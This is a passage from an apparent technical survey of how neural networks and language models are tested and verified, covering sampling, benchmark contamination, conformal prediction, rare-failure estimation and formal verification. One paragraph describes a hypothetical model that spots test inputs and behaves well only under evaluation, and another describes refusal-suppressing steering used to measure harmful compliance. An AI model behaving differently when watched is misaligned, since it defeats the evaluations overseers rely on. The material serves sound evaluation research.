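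The 2023 version that Kim and colleagues criticise uses the variances and covariances of the units' values to measure how widely they spread. Suppose two tests give a unit the values 10 and −10. The variance is 100. Adding tests with values 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so more testing has reduced the score. The measure's inventors proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with 10 and −10 come first, the tester ignores the other two and the score stays at 100. If the tests with 5 and −5 come first, the tester keeps all four and the final score is 62.5. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the images of a real test set 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10% below the highest.

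They also showed that a high coverage score may require few images. One coverage measure grouped the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 into 40 clusters, so 40 images, one from each cluster, covered them all. A random sample of 40 images would leave a gap of up to 19 percentage points between the estimated and true average error at 95% confidence, compared with 1.2 for the full 10,000.

### Covering the conditions that matter

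Developers can also define coverage by what the pictures show. Suppose they list ten conditions for the cat-and-dog classifier, such as lighting, distance, background and posture, and allow four values for each. This gives $4^{10}$, or about a million, combinations. Testing all of them would take a lot of work, but a few dozen well-chosen photographs can include every pair of values, for instance every posture in every kind of light. If most failures result from one or two conditions, this is an efficient way to look for them. Kim and colleagues describe a method that applies the same idea to features extracted by another network, and report that its scores correlate strongly with fault detection.

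The method finds only failures that involve the listed conditions. The physicists at LEP could have checked their magnets at every temperature and every beam energy without discovering the effect of the trains. Scorzato argues that the danger of leaving something out is greater for networks, because training selects the features and people have a poor understanding of which ones it selected. A developer may list ten conditions that matter to a person looking at the picture and miss that the classifier responds to a watermark that one website adds to its dog photographs.

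Each combination on the list also contains an enormous number of pictures. A single correctly labelled photograph of a black cat in poor light is enough to mark that combination as covered, but a classifier that mislabels a third of all such photographs would pass this test two times out of three.

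## Sampling inputs instead of covering them

A pollster can't ask every voter, but a random sample of 1,000 measures a party's support about as precisely in a country of 300 million as in one of five million. Random testing works the same way for a network. Suppose a classifier mislabels a share $p$ of the photographs from some source, and a developer draws $n$ of them independently. The share of mistakes in her sample then has mean $p$ and standard deviation

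$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

With $p=1\%$ and $n=10{,}000$, the standard deviation is 0.1 percentage points. The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many photographs, whereas halving the bound from a grid of tests takes $10^{236}$ times as many tests for a picture with 784 pixels.

Sampling is so much cheaper because errors on rare inputs, like the narrow bumps that fall between samples, hardly change the average.

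The estimate holds only if the test photographs are i.i.d., did not influence the network, and come from the same distribution as the photographs it will classify in use. Independence is easy to violate. Suppose the 10,000 test photographs are 100 frames from each of 100 videos, and the classifier gets each video either entirely right or entirely wrong. The test is then equivalent to only 100 independent draws, and the standard deviation of the estimate is 1 percentage point instead of 0.1.

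### Collecting ImageNet a second time

It is harder to check whether new photographs match those in the test set. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to draw a second test set from the same distribution as the first. ImageNet's creators had searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for each kind of object and paid people online to pick out the images that showed it. Recht and colleagues took photographs with similar upload dates from the same site and gave workers nearly the same instructions. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images for one kind of object, and at least ten workers judged each image.

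An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who select it. Recht and colleagues included original ImageNet images in the grids to measure their selection frequencies too, then chose ten new images for each class with a similar spread of frequencies. These 10,000 images make up ImageNet-V2.

Every classifier was about 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images. The best one's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Sampling error can't explain a drop this large, because with 10,000 images it is only about one point at 95% confidence.

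One suspect was the old test set, which developers had used for almost a decade to compare and tune their networks. If they had merely fitted their networks to those particular images, the newer networks should have lost most of their advantage on the new ones. But the ranking hardly changed, and the accuracies followed a straight line:

$$\text{new accuracy}\approx1.11\times\text{old accuracy}-20.2\% .$$

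Each one-point gain in accuracy on the old images came with a gain of slightly more than one point on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder, but they could not rule out that tuning had inflated every network's score on the old images by the same amount.

They also made two other test sets from the same candidates, changing only the rule for choosing images.

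| Rule for choosing new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies in ImageNet | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten most often selected of each kind | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from Flickr, and a developer could reasonably have called any of them a repeat of ImageNet. The choice of rule alone changed accuracy by 14 points.

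The first row is puzzling because the original images had an average frequency of 0.71 and should have been at least as hard. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the drop to a statistical bias. With only about ten workers per image, a measured frequency is noisy. If the new candidates include more poor images than the original collection did, a new image that eight out of ten workers selected is more likely to be a poor one that was selected that often by chance. After correcting for this, only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. So the two distributions differed even though careful researchers had matched them on the measure they thought mattered.

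The lookup classifier that Göring and colleagues certified at 23.1% error on ImageNet shows a similar effect. Its error rate was 20.9% on ImageNet and 37.5% on ImageNet-V2, where the bound rose to 43.0%. Part of the increase probably comes from the lookup, which they rebuilt for ImageNet-V2 with about 8,000 labelled photographs instead of 40,000. They attribute the wider margin between error and bound (5.5 points instead of 2.2) to the harder images, but it comes mostly from testing on 2,000 photographs instead of 10,000.

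Distributions can shift much further than this. Grote and colleagues mention that many early symptoms of COVID-19 lost their predictive value as the virus mutated. Using a model can also change the outcome it predicts, as when an epidemic forecast leads a government to impose a lockdown.

### Reused and leaked test sets

Tuning on a test set can make its error estimate badly wrong, although it did little visible damage to ImageNet. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 classifiers that label photographs by tossing a coin, and tests them all on the same 10,000 photographs. About half of them score below 50%. She reverses their answers, so that every classifier scores slightly above 50%, and lets all 1,000 vote. The vote gets about 60% of these photographs right but only 50% of any others. For 1,000 classifiers fixed in advance, a union bound would have allowed a gap of only 2.2 points between accuracy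 on the test set and accuracy on new photographs. The bound doesn't cover the vote, because she used the test results to build the vote.

Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why this didn't happen with ImageNet. Developers tend to notice a new network only when it clearly beats the previous best, so they learn little from each test. They also choose only among networks that ordinary training produces, which may be a small and fairly uniform group. Both explanations depend on how people behaved, so they don't guarantee that another test set would stay as reliable.

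Language models have a different problem, called contamination. Developers train them on much of the internet, which may include the test questions and their answers. Suppose a model has memorised a share $c$ of the questions and gets a share $a$ of the others right. Its score is then

$$c+(1-c)\,a .$$

With $c=20\%$ and $a=70\%$, the score is 76%. Adding questions doesn't help if the same share of them has leaked.

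One way to measure contamination is to test models on new questions. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote roughly a thousand school arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, and models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to lose more. The strongest models of the time lost very little. Contamination therefore inflates some models' scores more than others, and readers can't tell by how much from a published score alone.

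Testing a model on new questions is not enough if it behaves differently when tested. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, discuss the possibility of a model that uses clues in its input to recognise training and behaves well only then. For such a model, any recognisable difference between test prompts and real ones, even one that looks trivial to a person, could make the test worthless for estimating how the model behaves in use.

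### Prediction sets with a guarantee

When the data really are i.i.d., a developer can do more than report an average error. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, attaches a set of possible labels to each new photograph. The set contains the true label with a probability that the developer chooses in advance, such as 90%. The simplest version has four steps:

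1. Set aside $n$ labelled photographs that played no part in training. These are the calibration set.
2. For each one, calculate the score $s_i=1-p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to the true label. A high score means that the network did badly.
3. Sort the scores and let $q$ be the $k$-th smallest, where $k=(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, and $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate.
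4. For a new photograph, include every label to which the network gives a probability of at least $1-q$.

With 99 calibration photographs and $\alpha=10\%$, $k$ is 90. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.8, so the prediction set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.2. If the network gives a new photograph the probabilities 0.55 for "cat", 0.30 for "fox" and 0.15 for "dog", the prediction set is "cat or fox".

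The guarantee is

$$\Pr\big[Y\in C(X)\big]\ge1-\alpha ,$$

where $C(X)$ is the set for a new photograph $X$ and $Y$ is its true label. The proof is a matter of counting. The new photograph and the 99 calibration photographs are independent draws from one distribution, so the new one's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The chance that it is one of the 90 smallest is 90% (ties can only raise it), and in that case the set contains the true label.

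The proof holds even if the network is inaccurate. Sets from an untrained network would also contain the correct label 90% of the time, but they would include most of the possible labels. Conformal prediction is therefore much safer than trusting the network's own scores, because overconfident scores make the sets larger but don't invalidate the guarantee.

The 90% is an average over new photographs and over possible calibration sets. For a particular calibration set of 99 photographs, the true rate typically differs from 90% by about 3 points. With 9,999 photographs, the typical difference is 0.3 points.

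Averaging over photographs is the more serious limitation. The sets can be wrong far more often for one group, such as photographs taken at night, just as the blood-pressure ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25. A developer who wants the sets to be right for 90% of night photographs too can calibrate separately on those. This works for any group she can define in advance, as long as she has enough labelled examples from it.

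The theorem of Barber and colleagues implies that a 95% guarantee can't usefully hold for each individual photograph. Suppose there are two labels, "cat" and "dog", and a method guarantees for every distribution and every photograph that its set of labels includes the correct one at least 95% of the time. Suppose also that no single photograph has a positive probability. Take a photograph $x$ and a neighbourhood around it so small that the calibration set almost certainly contains nothing from it. The calibration data would look the same whether everything in this neighbourhood were a cat or a dog. The guarantee has to hold in both cases, so the set for $x$ must include "cat" at least 95% of the time and "dog" at least 95% of the time. It must therefore include both at least 90% of the time, which makes it nearly useless.

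A limit on how quickly the true label can change between similar photographs would rule out this construction, but we can't confirm such a limit from the calibration data alone.

### How many clean trials a rare failure needs

An average error of 1% may be good enough for sorting photographs. For a failure that could kill someone, people want to know whether the rate is one in a million or one in a billion, and a test will usually contain no failures at all. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

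$$p\approx\frac{\ln20}{n}\approx\frac3n .$$

If a network is tested on $n$ inputs drawn independently from the distribution it will be used on, and it fails on none of them, then with 95% confidence its failure rate on that distribution is below $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes three million trials without a failure. A network that fails once in a million uses would still fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses.

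Published tests are often far smaller. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites one that found no failures of a certain kind in 2,800 runs of a language model. If the runs were independent draws from actual use, the failure rate is below about one in 930, with 95% confidence. Popular models answer billions of queries a day, so a rate just below that limit could still mean millions of failures a day.

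The number of trials can also be misleading. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) used 9,000 responses per model, but only 90 different prompts. If none of the 9,000 responses had failed, the average failure rate on those 90 prompts would have been below one in 3,000. But the test would still have sampled only 90 prompts, so up to 3% of other prompts could have failed every time. The paper also multiplies the failure rate by the expected number of uses under three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful responses, and the broadest adds gibberish and all responses to prompts the model should have refused but didn't.

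In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody can measure the reliability of life-critical software by testing it. Aviation rules require fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Demonstrating this by the $3/n$ rule takes three billion hours without a failure, which is 340,000 years for one copy of the software or 340 years for 1,000 copies running at once.

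Engineers often combine unreliable parts into a reliable whole, so Butler and Finelli considered whether several independently written programs could check one another. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. If 1% of one program's failures happen at the same time as the other's, both fail together about once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often. Testing whether the overlap is small enough takes as long as testing the combined system. The same objection applies to a safety case that relies on two networks disagreeing when one is wrong, since separately trained networks often share mistakes.

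Butler and Finelli's conclusion is about what tests can show, so a program that can't be certified this way may still be extremely reliable. Their arithmetic is also less discouraging for a classifier than for an aircraft, because a computer that classifies 10,000 photographs per second can get through three billion in three and a half days. But someone has to know the right answers, and a person labeling one photograph per second without a break would need 95 years. An automatic checker could do it faster, but if it wrongly marks one in every thousand correct answers as a failure, it will raise about three million false alarms.

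### Making rare failures common

Researchers have tried to estimate failure rates from far fewer runs than it takes to see a failure. Most of these methods use importance sampling, which draws from a distribution where failures are common and then corrects for having done so. If $p$ is the original distribution and $q$ the new one,

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[\text{failure}]=\mathop{\mathbb E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1[x\text{ is a failure}]\right],$$

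where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose a language model gives a harmful answer to some request once in 10,000 attempts, and an altered version does so once in 10. If every harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the altered version, each one counts as a thousandth of a failure. In 500 attempts the altered version gives about 50 harmful answers, and the estimate is $50\times0.001/500$, or one in 10,000. The original model would probably have given none.

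Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made such altered versions by adding to a model's internal values a vector that makes the model less likely to refuse. They matched the results of direct sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave its single most likely answer to each, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when it gave 10,000 random answers per request.

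Each of these estimates applies to one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to what users will encounter.

Importance sampling can also go wrong without warning. If the original model fails in two ways and the altered version almost never fails in one of them, the sample will probably contain no example of that failure, and the estimate will be too low. Reichherzer and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when studying models that training had made less likely to write insecure programs. They created altered versions by reversing the effect of that training. Importance sampling worked well for short expressions that could be insecure in only one way, but its estimates for longer functions were sometimes far off.

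Alternatively, they measure the failure rate where it is high and extrapolate back. Let $\alpha$ now stand for how far they reverse the training, with $\alpha=-1$ for the trained model and $\alpha=0$ for the model before that training. They measure the failure rate at a single larger value of $\alpha$ and use the probabilities of the failing programs to estimate how quickly the logarithm of the rate changes there. They then assume it keeps changing at that speed and extend a straight line back to the two real models. Using both methods, they got 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, for rates down to about one in 100,000. This took around 1,000 labelled runs instead of hundreds of thousands. However, the line is not guaranteed to stay straight, and checking a rate of one in a billion directly would take far more runs.

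### Rare inputs

Wu and Hilton studied failures that depend on the input. They asked how often a given token would be the top prediction of each of three very small language models on a random input. For each model and each of eight input distributions, they ran the model on $2^{32}$ (about four billion) inputs to find the true probabilities. They then chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

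Two of their methods were forms of importance sampling that search for inputs likely to produce the token. A third splits the model's final internal state into two parts that are uncorrelated across the 65,536 runs, then combines every first part with every second part. This gives about four billion artificial states, and the method counts how many would produce the token, so it doesn't need to find an input that does. Importance sampling was more accurate overall, and all three methods beat ordinary sampling.

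Searching for inputs can fail even when the probability of an output is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input with a given output. A search would fail, so its estimate would be zero, but we could estimate the probability of each output by treating the function as random. A method that relies on a model's internals might work in cases where a search cannot.

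Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that Wu and Hilton had compared the methods only after adjusting the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without this adjustment, importance sampling often gave exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Recombining internal states gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens, because uncorrelated parts need not be independent. If the two parts are rarely extreme at the same time, combining parts from different runs makes an extreme total look more common than it is.

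Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into steps. It starts with a large set of internal states, keeps those closest to producing the token, generates new states similar to them, and repeats. If a tenth of the states are kept at each step, six steps correspond to a probability of one in a million. The estimates were less biased than those from recombination, but their accuracy varied more from token to token. Which method is better depends on how harmful it is to underestimate a risk compared with overestimating it.

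All these results are for single tokens and for inputs whose tokens Wu and Hilton drew independently, which gives strings of unconnected words. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used a similar series of steps to study whole responses from large commercial models, including how often a response becomes extremely long. They needed as few as 200 queries. But to define a probability, they had to construct an artificial distribution of prompts from random numbers, and changing this distribution changed the results substantially. They warn against reading the numbers as failure rates in actual use.

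### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do not need to produce failures. For each test query they measure the probability $p$, however small, that the model responds in some harmful way, and they track how the highest values grow with the number of queries. They assume that, far enough into the tail, the score $-\ln(-\ln p)$ of the worst query in $n$ rises linearly with $\ln n$. Results from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, make this plausible for many distributions.

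Suppose one query in 100 has a $p$ of at least $e^{-16}$ (about one in nine million), and one in 1,000 has a $p$ of at least $e^{-8}$ (about one in 3,000). The exponent has halved as the number of queries grew tenfold. If it keeps halving, the worst query in 10,000 will have a $p$ of about $e^{-4}$, or 2%, and the worst in 100,000 about $e^{-2}$, or 14%. A test of 1,000 queries would thus have given warning of a serious problem even if it produced no harmful response.

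Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest scores from 100 to 1,000 queries about making dangerous substances, then used it to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% of forecasts must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. The absolute error averaged less than two percentage points because most of the probabilities were very small.

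The forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. The researchers tested extrapolations only up to a thousandfold, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would mean running a billion queries.

The line can be wrong even when the distribution is fixed. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

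They trace such errors to the assumptions that the tail stays straight on this scale and that the test includes the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion uses will include about a hundred. The scores on ordinary prompts may not reveal that these prompts exist.

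Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast more accurate. During training they repeatedly split the inputs into a small test set and a large remainder, forecast the highest scores in the remainder, and adjust the weights to reduce the forecast's error. This cut the forecast's squared error on new inputs by a factor of about 60 in an artificial game about keeping a password secret, and by a factor of about 14 in a simulated maze with rare traps. Training can only improve the forecast for kinds of failure that appear in the training inputs, so a developer still has to find an example of each kind or assume that there are no others.

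## Cases where every input can be checked

Scorzato suggests avoiding the coverage problem by choosing tasks whose whole input space is available, such as reading printed characters in a few known fonts. Suppose a scanner reads 62 letters and digits in five fonts, and each character can sit in any of 100 positions. The scanner can receive only 31,000 different pictures, and a computer can run the network on all of them in seconds. The programmer who generated the pictures knows the right answer to each, and can therefore compute the exact error on every input.

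The list must also include everything that can vary without changing the character, such as the background and sensor noise. If noise can make each of 784 pixels slightly lighter, slightly darker or neither, each of the 31,000 pictures becomes $3^{784}$ pictures, or about $10^{374}$. Nobody would need to test them all if the network provably ignored noise, but trained networks usually ignore it only approximately, and Scorzato warns that this leaves room for adversarial examples. He would like networks to have no more parameters than the inputs have ways to vary, which he admits is hard to achieve.

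### Proving something about a whole box of inputs

A proof can cover far more inputs than anyone could test. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the usual approach. A program called a verifier receives a network, a set of inputs and a property the output should have, then searches the set for an input that violates the property. If it proves that no such input exists, the property holds for the whole set.

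The simplest method is interval arithmetic. Take a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and two units:

$$h_1=\max(x_1+x_2,0),\qquad h_2=\max(x_1-x_2,0),\qquad y=h_1-h_2 .$$

Suppose a developer wants to prove that $y$ never falls below −0.5. She passes the whole square of inputs through the network at once:

1. $x_1+x_2$ lies between 0 and 2, so $h_1$ does too.
2. $x_1-x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 1.
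3. $y$ is at least $0-1=-1$ and at most $2-0=2$.

These few additions cover infinitely many inputs, but the lower limit is too loose to prove the property. The true minimum of $y$ is 0. The limit is loose because interval arithmetic treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as if they had separate inputs. In fact, $y$ could reach −1 only if $h_1$ were 0, which requires both inputs to be 0, and $h_2$ were 1, which requires $x_1=1$.

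The looseness builds up from layer to layer. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals for some intermediate steps in networks that read handwritten digits, the final bounds moved by up to about 6 in a four-layer network and by almost 800 in a six-layer one. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says such methods can make "stupid mistakes" but work well in practice.

One improvement is to keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs. Between −1 and 1, the function $\max(z,0)$ lies on or below the straight line $(z+1)/2$, so $h_2\le(x_1-x_2+1)/2$. Since $h_1$ equals $x_1+x_2$ everywhere in the square,

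$$y\ge x_1+x_2-\tfrac12(x_1-x_2+1)=\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac32x_2-\tfrac12\ge-\tfrac12 ,$$

which proves the property.

Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact answer. If $x_1\ge x_2$, the second unit is on and $y=2x_2$. Otherwise it is off and $y=x_1+x_2$. Neither expression can be negative, so the minimum is 0. A complete verifier keeps splitting until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time. With $n$ units that could be on or off, it may need $2^n$ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

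### Collision avoidance with five inputs

Katz and colleagues tried their complete verifier on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. Engineers had replaced the original design, a table of more than two gigabytes, with 45 small networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible instructions: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system selects a network based on the previous instruction and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude.

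| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit (low scores are better) | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, never say "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, say "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
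| If the vertical separation is large, never order a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last instruction was "weak left", say that again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample found | 11 hours |

Each proof covers every combination of inputs in a large region, without any assumption about what happens between tested points. The 300 units have, in principle, $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, on-off patterns. For the first property, the verifier needed only about 37,000 splits per network, because it could rule out most patterns in large groups.

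Another property required that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and slow. It failed for 35 networks. The researchers decided the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous instruction. So a counterexample can reveal a mistake in the property rather than in the network. Katz and colleagues also used ordinary rounded arithmetic for speed, and say they cannot fully guarantee that rounding never led to a wrong result.

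The proofs also cover only single instructions, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a sequence of instructions and on how the aircraft respond. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) included the aircraft's motion for two simplified systems and verified both.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to do the same for the ACAS Xu prototype. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys the networks' advice instantly and an intruder that flies straight. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings given to the networks, so that only a limited number of inputs were possible. Then they worked backwards, one second at a time, from every situation in which the aircraft were at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, and ran the networks to find which earlier situations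 could lead there.

They usually found a near collision in less than a minute, and the near collision still occurred when they replayed the encounter without rounding. In one case the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system ordered a turn that brought it back in.

Bak and Tran proved that the system with rounded inputs was safe when the aircraft under control flew at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof required checking 3.7 million cases, which took 32 minutes. At slightly lower speeds the proof failed, and they found a near collision at 964 feet per second in an encounter where the altitudes were converging. In 150 million random simulations of such encounters, the highest speed at which they saw a near collision was 343 feet per second. Random simulation can show that near collisions are rare under the simulated conditions, but it is a poor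 way to find the speeds at which they can happen.

Rounding the inputs can create the kind of task that Scorzato recommends. The network then behaves like a large table, and an engineer can check every entry whatever the network's size or design. Bak and Tran expect rounding to make the controller slightly worse. Rounding helps only when there are few inputs.

### Shorter proofs from knowing how a network works

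An exhaustive check doesn't use any knowledge of how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked how much work such knowledge can save. They trained 151 tiny transformers (the type of network behind language models) to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are $64^4$, or about 17 million, possible inputs, and the right answer to each is obvious.

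The networks use a simple mechanism. They attend about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next smaller one, and copy the numbers they attend to. Gross and colleagues used this in two kinds of proof. The first checks only sequences with at most three different numbers, because a network that is right on all such sequences related to a given input must also be right on that input. The second saves more work by grouping small numbers together and assuming the worst about each group. Both proofs count a network's answer as wrong whenever they can't show that it is right.

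| Method | Guaranteed accuracy, averaged over the 151 networks | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | $2^{47}$, about 140 trillion |
| Check simple sequences | 95.3% | $2^{25}$, about 34 million |
| Use the whole mechanism | 70.2% | $2^{21}$, about 2 million |
| The same, without one refinement | 34.9% | $2^{21}$, about 2 million |

The first shortcut uses one four-millionth of the compute needed to run every input, and weakens the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Further shortcuts weaken it quickly, because the description of the mechanism is only approximately true. Each part of the network deviates from that description a little, apparently at random. These errors mostly don't build up, but the proof has to cover the case where they combine in the worst possible way. In one attempt, this made the bound on the error orders of magnitude larger than the actual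 error, which made the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

Sampling guarantees a higher average accuracy than either shortcut. If a network gets 99.9% of 10,000 random inputs right, its accuracy is at least 98.7% with 95% confidence. Unlike sampling, the shortcuts don't have a 5% chance of being wrong, but someone has to work out the mechanism first. They may be more useful for judging an explanation of a network by how short a proof it allows and how tight the resulting bound is, which is the purpose *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes. Running every input has the advantage of identifying each of the roughly 13,000 inputs that an average network in the study gets wrong.

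### The size of networks in verification today

Verifiers compete every year on the same problems and comparable hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results. The table lists some of the networks from the competition's problems, though the verifiers did not necessarily solve every problem for each network.

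| Task | Weights | Inputs | What a proof would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Every state within the stated limits |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Large regions |
| Artificial "lattice" networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | A whole square of inputs |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny changes to chosen images |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Tiny changes to chosen images |
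| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to between one and all of the pixels of chosen images |

The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to what verification can achieve. The networks for which a proof would cover every realistic input take only a handful of numbers as input. For photographs, verifiers try to prove a much weaker property called local robustness, which means that the network's label for one correctly labeled image stays the same if every pixel changes by at most some small amount.

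Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers that developers had trained specifically to make such proofs easier. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. These are the results for three of the six:

| Images and largest change per pixel (out of 255) | Labelled correctly | Correct and proved robust | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|
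| CIFAR-10, 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Robustness of this kind comes with lower accuracy. The ResNet-18 classifier that Bazinet and colleagues studied mislabels only 5.8% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 16.5% for the network in the first row and 42.8% for the one in the second.

If each of the 3,072 numbers in an image can move up or down by at most two steps, each proof in the first row covers $5^{3072}$, or about $10^{2147}$, variants of that image. But there are $256^{3072}$, or about $10^{7398}$, possible images, so 10,000 such proofs cover only about one in $10^{5247}$ of them. A proof for one photograph of a dog gives no information about the next one.

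If the test images are i.i.d. and played no part in training, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the 66.0% just as it does to ordinary accuracy. With 95% confidence, for at least 64.8% of new images from the same source, the network gives the correct label and keeps it under every change of up to two steps per pixel. This is stronger than a statement about average error because it holds even if an attacker chooses the worst such change to each image.

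Verifiers can have bugs too. The competition lists 94 results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and one from α,β-CROWN. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote much of it. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Rounding is also a problem, because many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the network rounds numbers when it runs. An input very close to the limit can therefore count as a counterexample on one machine but not on another.

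### Whether proofs can reach large models

The networks in these competitions have become much larger. Before 2017, the dedicated tools that Katz and colleagues knew of could handle only 10 to 20 units in a single hidden layer. Computer memory is one of the remaining limits, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin eased by spreading the calculation over two graphics processors. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) says that exact solvers and interval-like methods still work only for small networks, but predicts that verifying individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of weights.

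For language models, researchers have so far certified separate parts. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examined the first layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. For very small changes to five sampled inputs, its method proved 85% of one set of properties of the first layer, compared with 8.5% for interval arithmetic.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied simpler networks that stand in for parts of a language model and whose units, called features, are easier to interpret. They bounded how far a stand-in's output can differ from the original part's output when words in the input are replaced with synonyms. In GPT-2, the gap was larger in later layers. Special training reduced the certified gap by about 90% in one layer, but even then they could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 most active features that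 the feature would stay in the top 20. They had to construct the set of possible inputs separately for each layer because verifiers can't yet track that set through the whole model.

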